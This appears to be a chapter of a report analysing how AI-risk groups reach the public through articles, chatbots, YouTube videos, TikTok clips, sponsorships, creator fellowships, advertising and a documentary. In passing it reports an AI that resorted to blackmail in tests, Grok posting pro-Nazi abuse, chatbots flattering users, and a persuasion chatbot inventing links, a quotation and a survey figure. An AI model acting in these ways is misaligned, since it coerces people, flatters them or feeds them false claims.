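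Another commenter, lilly, sent the article to four friends who did not work on AI. All four favoured slowing AI down or adding safeguards, and three said that Yudkowsky or other experts knew far more than they did. But two found the tone excessive and said the argument skipped steps. One of them could not see why an AI would want the atoms people are made of, which the one-sentence version does not explain. lilly acknowledged that the four were not a representative sample.

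People in the field disagreed about whether the article would do more harm than good. jacquesthibs expected it to alienate people and cause the field to lose credibility. Others thought that an extreme position could make moderate ones more acceptable, or that any attention helped while so many people had never heard of the problem. Much of the argument was about the air strikes. One critic reworded a comment after someone pointed out that Yudkowsky was proposing a policy for certain circumstances, not calling for an immediate strike. Readers may judge a short text by its most quotable line alone. The physicist Max Tegmark later wrote a gentler piece for TIME that compared AI to an approaching asteroid. The forum post *Max Tegmark's new Time article* recommends it for newcomers.

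The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, regularly places opinion pieces. In 2021, Dutch national newspapers and magazines printed seven articles on AI and existential risk without its help, and it added two, in *De Telegraaf* and *Het Parool*. To get them published, it found academic partners, hired a freelance publicist with journalism experience, and kept submitting. It gives the two newspapers' combined readership as 1.2 million, and cites research in which 15 to 20% of readers changed their opinion after an opinion piece, about half of them lastingly. Multiplying these figures gives around 100,000 lasting changes of opinion, which is surely too high because most people who see a newspaper do not read every opinion piece in it.

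The group later tested its own articles, including four in TIME. Its director, Otto Barten, reports that between 34% and 50% of readers newly connected AI with human extinction, and that about half of this effect lasted. Barten explained the test, which the group also used for videos, in the LessWrong discussion of *We've automated x-risk-pilling people*, a post about a chatbot. People list the three events they think are most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years, read the article, and then make the list again. Anyone who adds AI or moves it up the list counts as a conversion, even if they take no action.

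With 50 people per article, each percentage could be off by 13 or 14 points, so the results can't show which article worked best. Naming AI straight after reading about it also partly reflects memory of the article. The lasting effect, on roughly a fifth of readers, is more informative, but it was measured in people who read the article because they were asked to in a survey.

### Question-and-answer sites and chatbots

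A question-and-answer site lets readers look up answers to their own doubts, which the writer of an opinion piece has to guess. AISafety.info's *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch* reported 280 answers on the site, with hundreds more in draft. Before its full launch, the site had about 20,000 unique visitors a month. Its team expected the two introductions to get between a few thousand and tens of thousands of views, but there seem to be no published figures on how many they got or whether they changed anyone's mind.

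The site also has a chatbot, Stampy. AISafety.info's *How does the Stampy chatbot work?* explains that it searches a curated collection of writing on AI safety, has a language model summarise the relevant passages, and links to the sources so that readers can catch anything it has made up. *Stampy chatbot usage recordings*, a review of sessions from June to early August 2024, found that many visits were very brief. Some people read the answer to a suggested question, but fewer asked another. A few outsiders had serious questions. Someone in São Paulo asked why a superintelligent AI wouldn't change its own objective, and a game programmer in Cape Town wanted advice on moving into AI safety. Others used it in Spanish and Chinese, apparently without trouble.

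In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants had to exchange only two messages with a chatbot, but they averaged seven turns over nine minutes. The conversations were 41 to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same AI model, and in one experiment 36 to 42% of the effect remained a month later. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI was more persuasive than its human opponents, who included four world debating champions.

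Costello and colleagues got similar results from a full dialogue and from a single message that addressed the reasons each person had just given, so the conversation itself may not matter. A web form where readers enter one objection and get one good answer might have much of a chatbot's effect, though nobody appears to have tried this for AI risk.

Mikhail Samin's *We've automated x-risk-pilling people* (2025) presents a chatbot built to convince people that AI could kill everyone. The chatbot asks users how helpful its answer was, on a scale that ends at "Completely changed my mind". The first 24 ratings had a median of 5 and an average of 4.46. The scale appears to run from zero to ten, judging by Samin's replies to commenters, which would make the typical rating middling. Samin warned that people who leave a rating may differ from those who don't. Some of the zeros came from people who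 already agreed, and people who came through ads gave higher ratings on average.

One commenter found that the chatbot had invented links, a quotation and a survey figure of 69%, and called it a "lying propaganda bot". Samin answered that the page warns about false links, that most conversations are about arguments and not surveys, and that the chatbot had said plainly that most researchers do not expect doom. This fairly answers the charge of propaganda, but a reader who finds one false figure has good reason to distrust the rest of what the chatbot says. Barten suggested testing the chatbot with the same before-and-after method used for the articles, on about 300 people, and Samin agreed to look into it.

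The chatbot also has trouble keeping its answers short. A designer who asked it one brief question got a "wall of text" and proposed a short answer with a "read more" button, since clicks on the button would also show how many people wanted more. Samin replied that the team had not worked out how to make the answers short and still valid.

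## Long explainer videos and short clips

People usually find an article by searching for it or following a link. On YouTube and TikTok, software picks a few videos from an enormous number to show each user. A group that makes a video about AI risk therefore depends on that software to reach viewers.

### How a feed decides who sees a video

A recommendation feed is a list of videos that a platform chooses for each user. YouTube's Todd Beaupré, quoted in Search Engine Journal, says the process is closer to pulling videos in for a viewer than pushing them out. When someone opens the homepage, the system looks for the videos that person is most likely to enjoy at that moment. A video about AI therefore competes with everything else the person might watch, including football highlights and cooking videos.

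According to YouTube's *Search & discovery tips*, when the system offers a video, it measures whether people click on it, ignore it or mark it "not interested". It also measures how long they watch, both in minutes and as a share of the video, and uses likes and surveys after viewing to judge whether they enjoyed it. Homepage suggestions depend mainly on what a person has watched before, while suggestions for what to watch next depend mainly on the video now playing.

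A video's total viewing time is the number of clicks multiplied by the average time viewers stay. Suppose YouTube shows a video's title and thumbnail (its preview image) on 1,000 homepages. If 40 people click and stay for ten minutes on average, the video gets 400 minutes of viewing. A better thumbnail that draws 80 equally interested people would bring 800 minutes, with no change to the video. But if the extra 40 people feel misled and leave after half a minute, the total is only 420 minutes, and average viewing time falls from ten minutes to just over five.

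Creators work hard on a video's opening. YouTube advises them to give viewers what the title and thumbnail promise within the first few seconds, because that is when viewers decide whether to stay. It also suggests making a specialist subject more appealing by starting from an everyday problem, for example by replacing "In-depth analysis of economics in the coffee market" with "Why Is Your Coffee So Expensive?"

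Topic matters even more, because it limits how many people could be interested. A well-made video can still lose viewers to other channels' videos that are doing better that week. Drew Spartz, who runs the AI risk channel Species, says a video 10% better than its competitors might get ten times as many views.

A TikTok clip starts playing as soon as the user swipes to it, so its first second or two has to persuade them to keep watching, much as a title and thumbnail persuade people to click on a video. TikTok says its system predicts how likely a user is to like, share, comment on, finish or skip each clip, combines these predictions into a score, and shows the highest-scoring clips. It then replaces clips that are too similar to their neighbours. Most social networks begin by asking new users whom they want to follow. TikTok instead starts from indirect signs of interest, such as how long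 someone watches a video, as Kaplan, Patel and colleagues point out in *When ‘For You’ Isn’t for You*.

TikTok is more likely to recommend a clip if it predicts that viewers will share it, and a link shared in a group chat reaches people who had not been recommended the clip.

Feeds can help AI risk groups reach people who have never searched for AI. Someone may be shown a clip about it and, after watching to the end, be shown more. But a system that relies on past viewing will tend to recommend a documentary about AI to people who already watch documentaries or videos about technology. A video can therefore get ten million views and still miss most of the people who never watch either. Neither company discloses how much weight it gives each signal, so most advice about "the algorithm" is guesswork, and creators learn more by testing.

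### How AI in Context makes a video

AI in Context, the 80,000 Hours channel, is an example of a well-funded team using this system. The charity decided to start a video programme in mid-2024, partly because of how people were engaging with video compared with written work (80,000 Hours, 2025). Chana Messinger joined in early 2025 to run it. Aric Floyd, a former actor, presents the videos and helps write them.

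The first video took about nine weeks to make and the second about 11. The team starts from a running list of dozens of topics and looks for a story it can use to explain technical points, because it does not want to make pure explainers. For each promising idea, it drafts a title, an opening and the case for and against. This stage took up to three weeks for the second video but almost no time for the first, which adapted *AI 2027*.

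The outline and script take another three or four weeks. Writing is the team's worst bottleneck. Both scripts were still changing at the last minute, which meant extra filming and voiceovers. Shooting takes only two or three days, in a rented studio with a hired crew and cinema cameras. Editing then takes about four and a half weeks, and reviewers can leave more than 200 comments in a single round. After the launch, the team rests for a week or two.

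Direct costs came to about $50,000 for the first video and $64,000 for the second, which used a more expensive crew and studio in the San Francisco Bay Area. The first also took around 450 hours of staff time, and Messinger assumes the second took about the same.

Work on the thumbnail continues after the launch. The team makes dozens of thumbnails for each video, and YouTube lets creators show different ones to different viewers and compare the results. Tests run for about six hours because results after three hours often change. Someone on the team watches the figures almost continuously for the first few days. At least two of the three thumbnails that had won by spring 2026 were made after their video came out. The team once tried to pick a winner in advance by running paid advertisements, but the results did not predict performance on YouTube well. Large text and graphs have done well,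 while the presenter's face helps only sometimes.

The team prefers to launch midweek so that staff are at work for these tests. The day probably matters little, since YouTube says the time of publication is not known to affect how many people watch a video in the long run.

### Two results and several explanations

The first video, *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, came out in July 2025. The second, *If you remember one AI disaster, make it this one*, followed on 2 October. It describes how Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began posting pro-Nazi abuse on Twitter and calling itself "MechaHitler". The table gives both videos' results up to December 2025, when both were past their peak.

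| | *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence* | *If you remember one AI disaster* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Watch hours | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Average share watched | 29% | 35% |
| New subscribers | about 197,000 | about 50,000 |
| Traffic from outside YouTube | 4% | 1.1% |

The team had expected the first video to get between 15,000 and 50,000 views. Even the second video got more than 50 times the upper estimate.

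The share watched is less impressive, though the average view covered 29% of the first video, which is in line with two older 80,000 Hours videos, on AI (23%) and biosecurity (35%). Long videos tend to have low percentages because fewer people will sit through them. The first video is 34 minutes long, so the average view lasted about ten minutes, which is a long time to spend on a subject the viewer did not go looking for. But no more than about 29% of views can have reached the end, so a call to action in the last minute misses at least seven views in ten.

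The second video's figures are not quite consistent. Dividing watch hours by views gives a little over nine minutes per view for each video, but 35% of the second would be more than 13 minutes. Until someone explains the discrepancy, it is safer not to conclude that people watched the second video for longer.

The team credits the first video's success mainly to its story, its cinematic look and Floyd's presenting, along with a strong opening, an emotional ending and constant changes to the thumbnail and title. The cinematic style was partly luck, because the team had planned something closer to a news explainer before hiring Phoebe Brooks, a film director. An announcement also went to the 500,000 people on the 80,000 Hours mailing list, but they would have made up less than 6% of the views even if all of them had watched. The proportion of people who clicked rose over time, which suggests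 that people who came across the video on YouTube were more interested than the newsletter's readers.

Messinger suggests that the second video did less well because people shared it less, its story weakened in the second half, and a new channel's second release is less of a novelty. Sharing cannot directly account for much of the gap. Visitors from outside YouTube supplied roughly 360,000 views of the first video and 30,000 of the second, while the total gap was more than six million. Early shares may have had a larger indirect effect if they helped YouTube work out who would like the video. Hank Green, a famous creator, praised the second video and told his followers to watch it twice so that YouTube would show it to everyone. The team found no visible increase in views, although many new subscribers said they had come because of him.

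The topic is a simpler explanation. *AI 2027* was already well known as a text, and it told a story about everyone's future. Grok's outburst was old news by October, and the story was partly about Musk. Viewers criticized the video as both too gentle and too harsh on him. Two videos are too few to tell whether the topic made the difference, because they differed in subject, story, timing and channel size.

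The second video partly tested whether high production values, a strong story and a length of 35 to 40 minutes would work on a subject the team had chosen and written up itself. It got 2.7 million views, which suggests that the first video's success was not just luck. It is unclear whether the expensive cameras were necessary, because the team has never released a cheap version of the same script.

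Popularity is also weak evidence of what viewers understood. Matt Reardon criticised the first video for telling a story without making an argument, and other critics questioned its accuracy. The team itself felt it had been "circling around" its main message. In its third video (March 2026), the team tried to go through one whole argument for existential risk from loss of control, based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *New Video* (Messinger and Floyd, 2026) describes the result as a mixture of dramatised fiction, explanation and interviews with people who hold a range of views on the book, including a sitting congressman and Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Donald Trump. Floyd interviewed Nate Soares for five hours. The team also built a new web page to help viewers decide what to do next, because it thought the earlier videos had been unclear about this.

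Some responses to that post raised doubts about whether viewers could follow the video, which view counts don't measure. Jacob Peacock liked the video but thought it might be too technical for a general audience, and asked whether the team had tested it on one. Simon Newstead didn't understand why the AI in the story released a virus, or why it then killed everyone.

By May 2026 all three videos had passed a million views, with the first at ten million and the second at three million. The channel had also won a Webby, an award for online work, in a category the public votes on. 80,000 Hours' *Senior Video Operations*, a job advertisement from that month, describes a full-time team of four that had another video in production, planned a second channel and wanted to reach people on Chinese platforms.

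The team had more staff but was not yet releasing videos more often. The third video came out more than five months after the second, partly because the team avoided the holidays and chose an ambitious subject. Messinger had said in December that an average of more than three months per video would be too slow if powerful AI may arrive soon.

### Species and Rational Animations

Species and AI in Context both made long videos about *AI 2027*, but in different styles. Spartz's video for Species used an animated timeline and dramatic music. AI in Context's later video put Floyd in a studio and used board game pieces to represent the companies and countries. Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker, said that Spartz's version made him feel the scenario and that AI in Context's made it more concrete. A group without an actor or a studio could copy the Species approach more easily, but would give up the trust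 that some viewers place in a familiar face.

Rational Animations makes animated films with no on-screen presenter, many of them adapted from existing essays and stories, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky's "That Alien Message". Adapting a finished text avoids much of the writing that delays AI in Context. Animation can also show things no camera could film, and releasing a film in another language takes only a new voice track. But correcting a scene means redrawing it, so animation is better suited to ideas that will still be true in a few years than to current news.

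AI in Context also took the stories for its first and third videos from existing texts, *AI 2027* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A good source text saves weeks of planning, but the difference in view counts between the two videos suggests that it does not guarantee a large audience.

### Michaël Trazzi's daily clips

After spending months directing a documentary about SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, Trazzi turned to a much quicker format. In July 2025 he began posting short clips from other people's interviews on TikTok and YouTube every day. The clips had about 1.3 million views in the first four weeks, a million of them in the last two. He then raised money to continue full-time until the end of the year, with a target of 6.5 to 10 million views. Between 24 August and 7 September the clips had another 2.4 million views, split evenly between the two platforms, which was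 more than twice the pace needed to meet his most optimistic forecast.

Trazzi spent five or six hours a day listening to podcasts to find good moments, and two or three more on editing, captions and sound. He cut three to five clips and posted only the best, because he believes TikTok favours accounts that post no more than three times a day. Marcus Abramovitch, who makes grants on the funding site Manifund, thought students or people in cheaper countries could do the same job for a fraction of the pay, but nobody has tested this. Spartz disagreed with him, saying it normally takes years to have any success on YouTube and that Trazzi's results put him in about the top 2% of channels.

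Trazzi mainly argued that AI risk groups had neglected short clips. Most were competing for people who watch long YouTube videos, while TikTok had 150 million active users in the United States and Britain. He particularly wanted to reach talented young people, and gave the example of Alice Blair, who had left MIT to work at the Center for AI Safety. Blair replied that she had never used TikTok, and had started reading LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, before she heard of TikTok. She suspected that many of the most capable and motivated people avoid such apps on purpose.

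The viewer data also surprised Trazzi, because it went against his original idea of the audience. Most viewers of the clips were over 24, many were over 34, and they came mainly from rich countries such as the United States. An older audience weakens the case for using clips to recruit students, but it makes clips more useful for voter pressure, since older viewers are more likely to vote. One commenter suggested that 10,000 people who think about AI safety when they vote might be worth as much as one more person working on it full-time.

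Blair's objection does not affect the claim of neglect because, as Trazzi replied, anyone who avoids all social media is out of reach of long videos too. Trazzi's argument depends on how many people who watch clips would never have seen a longer video on the subject, and he had no figure for that.

The content of the most popular clips is a bigger problem. Trazzi sorts his clips by how directly they deal with AI safety. The table shows the examples he gave in August 2025.

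| Type of clip | Speaker and subject | Views |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fully about AI safety | Tristan Harris on an AI that resorted to blackmail in tests | 176,000 |
| Fully about AI safety | Daniel Kokotajlo on very rapid AI progress | 55,000 |
| Partly about AI safety | Sam Altman on chatbots that flatter their users | 400,000 |
| Partly about AI safety | Ilya Sutskever on AI doing every human job | 156,000 |
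| About AI being important | Sam Altman on whether ChatGPT logs stay private in a lawsuit | 600,000 |

The best-known speaker and the most everyday subject drew the most views, which is consistent with YouTube's advice about coffee. A clip of Yudkowsky saying that everyone will die got 68,000 views later that month, while a clip of Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, on what AI would do in the next year or two got 1.2 million. These are only a few examples, and fame may explain more of the difference than subject does. Even so, a total of several million views overstates how many people heard anything about AI risk. Trazzi answers that lighter clips make people more receptive to serious ones later, provided that the feed shows them some.

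### Whether clips lead to anything more

One YouTube creator decided against short clips because the people who make them are known for having little influence over their audiences. They struggle to get viewers to buy a product or join an online group, let alone a protest. As evidence, the creator notes that companies pay 10 to 100 times less for a view of a short clip than for a view of a long video, and they presumably pay for results. Podcasts do best by this measure. Many short-form creators also try and fail to move into long videos, while makers of long videos can produce clips without much trouble.

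The price gap is weaker evidence than it seems. A view of an AI in Context video lasts nine or ten minutes and a view of a clip may last 30 seconds, so we would expect a gap of about 20 times from the difference in time alone. Advertisers are also trying to win customers, who need only a little persuading to try a new shampoo. Getting someone to think about human extinction is a different task, and nobody knows whether the same ratio applies to it.

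Trazzi's own figures offer some support for the creator. Of the viewers in his first month, 3 or 4% liked, shared, commented or followed. About 0.5% opened his profile, and those roughly 5,000 visits led to 4,000 views of the three videos he had pinned there. The profile did not yet link to anything else. In the two weeks to 7 September, 1.2 million TikTok views brought him about 3,600 new followers, or 0.3% of views. AI in Context's videos gained subscribers at about seven times that rate. Following matters less on TikTok, because the feed also shows people clips from accounts they don't follow, but the difference is still large.

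Trazzi deliberately left calls to action out of the clips. A request at the end makes people swipe away instead of letting the clip play again, so TikTok shows it to fewer people. People who make short clips therefore often have to choose between reaching more viewers and asking them for something. This is less of a problem in long videos, because a presenter can make a request halfway through without losing most of the audience.

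Trazzi responds to such doubts by arguing that clips do not need to produce action by themselves. He says most people who end up working on AI safety came across the subject several times, from different sources, before they did anything, which he calls "progressive exposure". In his view, each clip adds a little, the feed shows more to anyone interested, and curious people will find the longer material on their own. He also recalls the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel saying that about 30% of his show's growth came from short clips.

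It is plausible that people need several exposures, but Trazzi's examples are weak evidence that clips can provide the first one. By his own account, he came to understand *AI 2027* by starting with a long podcast interview, then reading the full text and watching the videos by Species and AI in Context. He worked on clips only at the end, as an editor. Patel's experience is more relevant, but his clips advertise his own podcast, so a viewer who likes one knows where to find the rest. Trazzi's clips come from dozens of interviews, and a viewer who wants more has to work out where each one came from.

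A podcast could cheaply test whether clips lead people to listen to full episodes. It could release clips from a randomly chosen half of its episodes, then compare how many people listened in full to episodes with and without clips. If the episodes with clips did no better, clips would have to be justified by what they achieve on their own.

The disagreement is partly about purpose. Someone who has never heard of AI risk can learn from a one-minute clip that serious people are worried. Each further minute probably adds less, which favours short clips for introductions. Persuading someone to write to a politician or change career takes longer, because they need reasons and some trust in whoever is asking. One person who compared the formats would choose about five or six million viewers of an hour-long video over 100 million viewers of a two-minute one. Another preferred the two-minute video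 if the long one reached only four million. Neither had data on how quickly the value of an extra minute declines.

### Podcasts for people who prefer to listen

Podcasts are often left out of this argument, although about a fifth of Americans prefer to get their news by listening. People can also play podcasts while they drive or cook. For someone who is busy and already curious, an interview can cover as much as a long essay.

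Interview podcasts have small audiences compared with successful videos. Lucia De Santis, recruiting for 80,000 Hours in August 2026, said its interviews reach tens of thousands of people, and that officials and people at the big AI companies often tell the team the episodes help them do their jobs. If the aim is to inform people who make decisions, a thousand such listeners may matter more than a million views of a clip. Patel's podcast can similarly charge advertisers high prices because its listeners include investors and gifted students.

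An interview doesn't need the script, set or camera crew that slow AI in Context down, but making good ones regularly still takes staff. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* for late 2025 lists seven people on the podcast, soon to be ten, and four on video. The charity has also started a feed of its articles read aloud. This is probably the cheapest way to serve people who like a long text's content but will not read it, because the articles are already written.

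Podcasts also provide material for the other formats. Trazzi's clips come largely from long interviews, and a single conversation can reach both officials who listen to all of it and strangers who see a 40-second clip.

### Choosing a format

The table shows which formats suit common purposes. The costs come from AI in Context and Trazzi, who were both unusually successful, so a new group should expect to spend as much and reach far fewer people.

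| Purpose | Budget and deadline | Format that fits best |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Make strangers aware that AI risk exists | About $2,000 a week for one full-time editor; results within weeks | Daily short clips, with a longer video pinned to the profile |
| Respond to an event in the news | Little money; a few days | A short clip, or a guest appearance on an established show |
| Explain a whole argument to the public | $50,000 or more, plus about 450 staff hours; at least two or three months | A long video built around a story |
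| Get viewers to do something specific | The same as for a whole argument, or less on an existing channel | A long video with the request well before the end |
| Inform officials and people in the field | A small permanent team; months to build an audience | A podcast |
| Reach interested people who do not read | Very little, if the text exists; days | An audio version of the article |

A deadline can rule out an otherwise good format. If parliament will vote on a bill in six weeks, a documentary that takes nine weeks to make will come out too late. With a year to prepare, a group could make a long video, test several thumbnails and cut its own clips from the footage.

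At the rate Trazzi proposed, $10,000 would pay for five weeks of clips, but less than a quarter of the direct costs of AI in Context's first video. A cheaper long video is risky, because a few videos get nearly all the views and most new channels never make one of them. A group with a good speaker and little money may do better to approach a channel that already has an audience. Messinger, for example, has appeared on Computerphile, a popular computer science channel whose viewers already choose to watch technical videos. The group gives up control of the title, thumbnail and edit, but the host already knows how to get people to click.

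## Paying for reach: sponsorship, creator training, advertising and film

ControlAI has got far more views by paying established YouTube channels than by posting on its own. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in April that all the videos on ControlAI's channel together got just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026. A single paid collaboration with another channel got 1.6 million, and an episode of Hank Green's science programme SciShow that ControlAI sponsored got 1.8 million.

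Payment helps partly because feeds favour what people already watch, and SciShow has millions of viewers while a new campaign channel has almost none. Many of the 1.8 million would probably have watched SciShow that week whatever the subject, so ControlAI was paying for a change of topic. This helps reach people who would never click on a campaign group's video. It may have been less useful with Green, who had also interviewed critics of AI companies and a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* without a sponsor, and might have covered AI on SciShow anyway.

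Other groups probably won't get a million views from each deal. Axios' *YouTube sponsorships surge 54% as brands bet on creators* (2025) reports that 65,759 sponsored videos had 19.1 billion views in the first half of 2025, an average of about 290,000. ControlAI's two videos each got five or six times that average, but they are unlikely to be typical of its roughly 14 collaborations with creators, not all of which were paid.

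Sponsorship also tends to reach viewers who already follow science or AI, and probably misses people who watch only football or make-up videos. AI safety groups mostly approach science educators and people who already post about AI, according to the Inquirer. Examples are the hosts of Veritasium, a science channel with more than 20 million subscribers, and Catherine Goetze, who posts tips on TikTok about using AI.

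### Two ways to train creators

Sponsorship pays for one video at a time, while training programmes try to produce creators who will keep making videos, ideally for audiences that science channels don't reach.

The Frame Fellowship ran for eight weeks in San Francisco between January and March 2026, with 11 creators chosen from more than 150 applicants. Its advertisement, *The Frame Fellowship*, offered flights, housing, meals, a stipend and help with production costs. At least 60% of fellows' posts had to be about AI's effects on society, which could mean automation at work as well as catastrophe. Established creators, including Rob Miles and the AI in Context team, advised the fellows mostly in the first week, so that they could spend the rest of the programme making videos.

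Frame's co-founder, Singh (2026), reports more than 260 pieces of content and an estimated seven million views in *The Quest To Find The Next Big Communicators In AI Safety*. That averages about 27,000 views per piece and 640,000 per fellow, but views probably varied widely. One fellow, Mateus De Sousa, went from an average of 20,000 views per video to 200,000. Ten videos with 200,000 views each would make up more than a quarter of the cohort's total.

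The training's effect on these results is hard to tell, because several fellows arrived with an audience and would have posted something that winter anyway. Before Frame, Singh had helped run a campaign in which five creators reached 2.5 million views, an average of 500,000 each, without a residential course. Michaël Trazzi, who was also a Frame fellow, had got 2.4 million views in two weeks of 2025 with his daily clips. At that pace, one editor would pass the whole cohort's total in six weeks. Frame could estimate its effect better by comparing the fellows' progress with that of the applicants it nearly accepted.

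More encouragingly, Singh reports that 60% of the fellows later received funding or contracts from organisations such as ControlAI, the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute. Seismic Foundation hired De Sousa to work on content strategy. This is some evidence of the fellows' talent, but these organisations belong to the same small field as Frame and want the same subject covered, so an offer from a broadcaster would be more independent evidence.

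Frame also reached some people whom science channels tend to miss. Janet Oganah, who posts on TikTok as JatGPT, mostly covers AI through work and jobs. She told the Inquirer that about 70% of her audience are women and that she has followers in East Africa, the African diaspora, Britain and the United States.

Fellows told Singh that eight weeks was too short, so the second cohort ran for ten weeks, from 7 September to 15 November 2026. Its 14 members included former BBC and CNBC journalists and an advertising director with two awards from the Cannes Lions festival. There seem to be no published results yet. A higher view count than the first cohort's would not necessarily mean that the training had improved, because some of these fellows had already reached tens of millions of people.

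Six of the 14 were also due to work with a particular organisation, such as the Center for AI Safety or the Midas Project, which campaigns to hold AI companies accountable. Singh had proposed this arrangement to spread the organisations' messages. It gives creators experts who can check their facts, but it also makes the creators more like spokespeople.

In July 2026 the Plz Don't Kill Us fellowship housed nearly 60 creators, many of them beginners, rent-free at Lighthaven, a former hotel in Berkeley where the AI safety field holds many of its events. Each creator had to post a video of at least 15 seconds by midnight every day or leave. The video could be about anything, as long as it was not needlessly cruel or "neglectfully misinformed". Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us* describes organisers urging fellows to be silly instead of making AI safety content. The Machine Intelligence Research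 Institute paid part of the cost.

| | Frame, first cohort | Plz Don't Kill Us |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length | Eight weeks | One month |
| Creators | 11 | Nearly 60 |
| Subject | At least 60% about AI's effects on society | Free choice |
| Output | More than 260 pieces, short and long | One short video per person per day |
| Views | About seven million (estimate) | No published total; one video passed six million |
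| Known results for fellows | 60% received funding or contracts | No count yet |

The writer Aella and Ronny Fernandez of Lighthaven, who organised the programme, hoped that creators with an audience for other subjects would come to care about AI and start talking about it unprompted. Avalon Warren, who has more than 1.3 million followers for videos about hair, make-up and fashion, came close to this when she posted during the programme about a security breach involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The organisers also wanted to get to know people who might become famous, so they could ask them for help later.

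Another organiser, keltan, hoped for more views per dollar than advertising. After the month ended, keltan thought the main achievement was finding "highly valuable people" whom nobody had noticed. That is much harder for an outsider to check than views per dollar. When Transformer published its article, the organisers had not yet done a full review but were already inviting applications for next time.

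View counts would anyway be a poor measure of how well this programme introduces people to AI risk. Its most viewed video was a joke about a woman texting her ex-boyfriend. Its most viewed video about AI was a TikTok by the science communicator Avisha NessAiver, which corrected false claims about how much water data centres use. It got more than six million views, almost as many as Frame's whole first cohort got. But its message was that people worry too much about one effect of AI. This may have earned viewers' trust, which could help if NessAiver later talks about AI risk, but it did not introduce them to the subject.

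### Why free choice led to one message

Fellows at Plz Don't Kill Us could say what they liked, but those who talked about AI risk tended to agree. Fernandez said he would encourage a fellow who wanted to argue against taking existential risk seriously. Transformer's reporter watched hundreds of the videos and saw none that made that argument.

Selection probably explains some of this. Aella and Fernandez made almost all the admissions decisions, and nearly every fellow the reporter spoke to had applied because of Aella. Some fellows were already worried about existential risk and disliked short videos, but made them for the cause. The setting must have mattered too, because fellows lived for a month in a centre of the AI safety world, with visits from Eliezer Yudkowsky and other specialists. Fernandez acknowledged that people who think the organisers are cool have a reason to agree with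 them, and said that a fellowship becomes an "indoctrination camp" by accident unless its organisers work hard to prevent it.

Some fellows may also have heard the arguments and found them convincing. Anonymous surveys before they arrived and six months after they went home would help to distinguish real changes of mind from polite agreement. Opinions adopted to fit in should fade once fellows leave.

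CJ the X, a video essayist who mentored the fellows, doubts that such a programme can reach people who don't already agree with its founders. The founders avoid moral arguments that might divide people, such as attacks on billionaires or appeals to family values. CJ thinks those arguments would move a wider audience, and advised the organisers to give up control of the narrative. This advice is close to Alex McCoy's case for a broad coalition, and it has the same drawback for a funder concerned about extinction, because creators who are free to choose their subject may talk about jobs instead.

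A funder also has to accept the programme's style. The application form contained a deliberately off-putting sexual question, which many people worried about existential risk begged the organisers to remove. Fernandez kept it partly to show that the programme had no public relations department. The question may have attracted creators who dislike polished campaigns, but any embarrassment would also fall on the research institute that helped pay for the programme.

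### The Future of Life Institute's grants and advertisements

The Future of Life Institute's Digital Media Accelerator gives grants to creators, who make their own material. It prefers people who already have a following and will cover AI regularly. Its suggestions include a TikTok account for daily AI news, a newsletter that explains safety research, and a short series on jobs from a channel that normally covers education. Recipients must disclose the grant to their audience.

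In April 2026, the application form listed planned spending of $100,000 a month, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. That would cover the direct costs of two videos a month like AI in Context's first, or pay about 11 people to make clips full-time at Trazzi's rate.

The institute influences what viewers hear mainly by choosing whom to fund. Since September 2026 it has prioritized content about the industry's race to replace people, harms and incidents caused by advanced AI, and how people might lose control of it. A creator who thinks the danger is exaggerated would have little reason to apply. Still, a grant for a year of videos gives creators more freedom to express their own opinions than a fee for one video with an agreed message.

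The institute has more control over its advertising. In February 2026 it launched Protect What's Human, a campaign for AI regulation that began in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. Hardin (2026), in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*, announced that spending could reach $8 million, starting with a six- or seven-figure sum in each state. Combs (2026), in *Protect what's human*, called the campaign an "$8 million advertising blitz", which treats the upper limit as the budget.

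There seems to be no public total for the institute's spending. Huxiu's *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (2026), a Chinese commentary hostile to both sides of the AI debate, puts the North Carolina budget at $1.2 million, for local television, streaming services and social media, but gives no source. It also describes a recruitment page on which the campaign's public relations firm offers to pay builders, teachers, parents and veterans for videos, however few followers they have. If that is right, the campaign is paying people who seem familiar to viewers, and will have to find an audience for their videos separately.

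The advertisements appeal to work and family. One praises the hands that built America and says that a machine can't "teach a son right from wrong". This approach fits the message survey by Trippenbach and colleagues, where messages about jobs and children did better than messages about existential risk. But the advertisement doesn't tell viewers that anybody fears losing control of AI. ControlAI takes the opposite approach and tells politicians about extinction from the start.

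Hardin also reports that large majorities in all five states already support regulating AI. If so, the campaign can't achieve much by persuading more people to support regulation. It has to make AI matter more to people when they vote, or make politicians notice a view that voters already hold. Polls on support for regulation would not measure either effect. A better survey would ask voters to name the issues they care about most, without suggesting AI, and compare the five states with similar ones where the advertisements did not run.

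Groups backed by the AI industry are also paying to reach the public. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that Build American AI, a group linked to Leading the Future, would spend at least $10 million on advertising by the spring of 2026. Tech Oversight (2026), a group critical of large technology companies, quotes a WIRED report that marketing agencies were offering influencers $5,000 per TikTok video to spread Build American AI's warnings about China. Safety groups' paid messages will therefore probably compete with opposing ones.

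### *The AI Doc* in cinemas and at home

A documentary can hold people's attention for much longer than an advertisement, but only if they choose to watch it. *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* follows its co-director, Daniel Roher, who is about to become a father and wants to know what AI will mean for his child. Roher interviews people who expect disaster, then people who expect great benefits. Focus Features released the film in 786 American cinemas on 27 March 2026.

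Few people saw *The AI Doc* in US cinemas. It took $1,271,825 over two weeks, according to The Numbers, just over half of it in the first weekend. At about $12 a ticket, that is roughly 106,000 people. The average cinema sold fewer than 70 tickets in the first three days. If everyone stayed for all 104 minutes, the cinema run produced at most about 180,000 hours of viewing, compared with 1.4 million hours for AI in Context's first video by December 2025.

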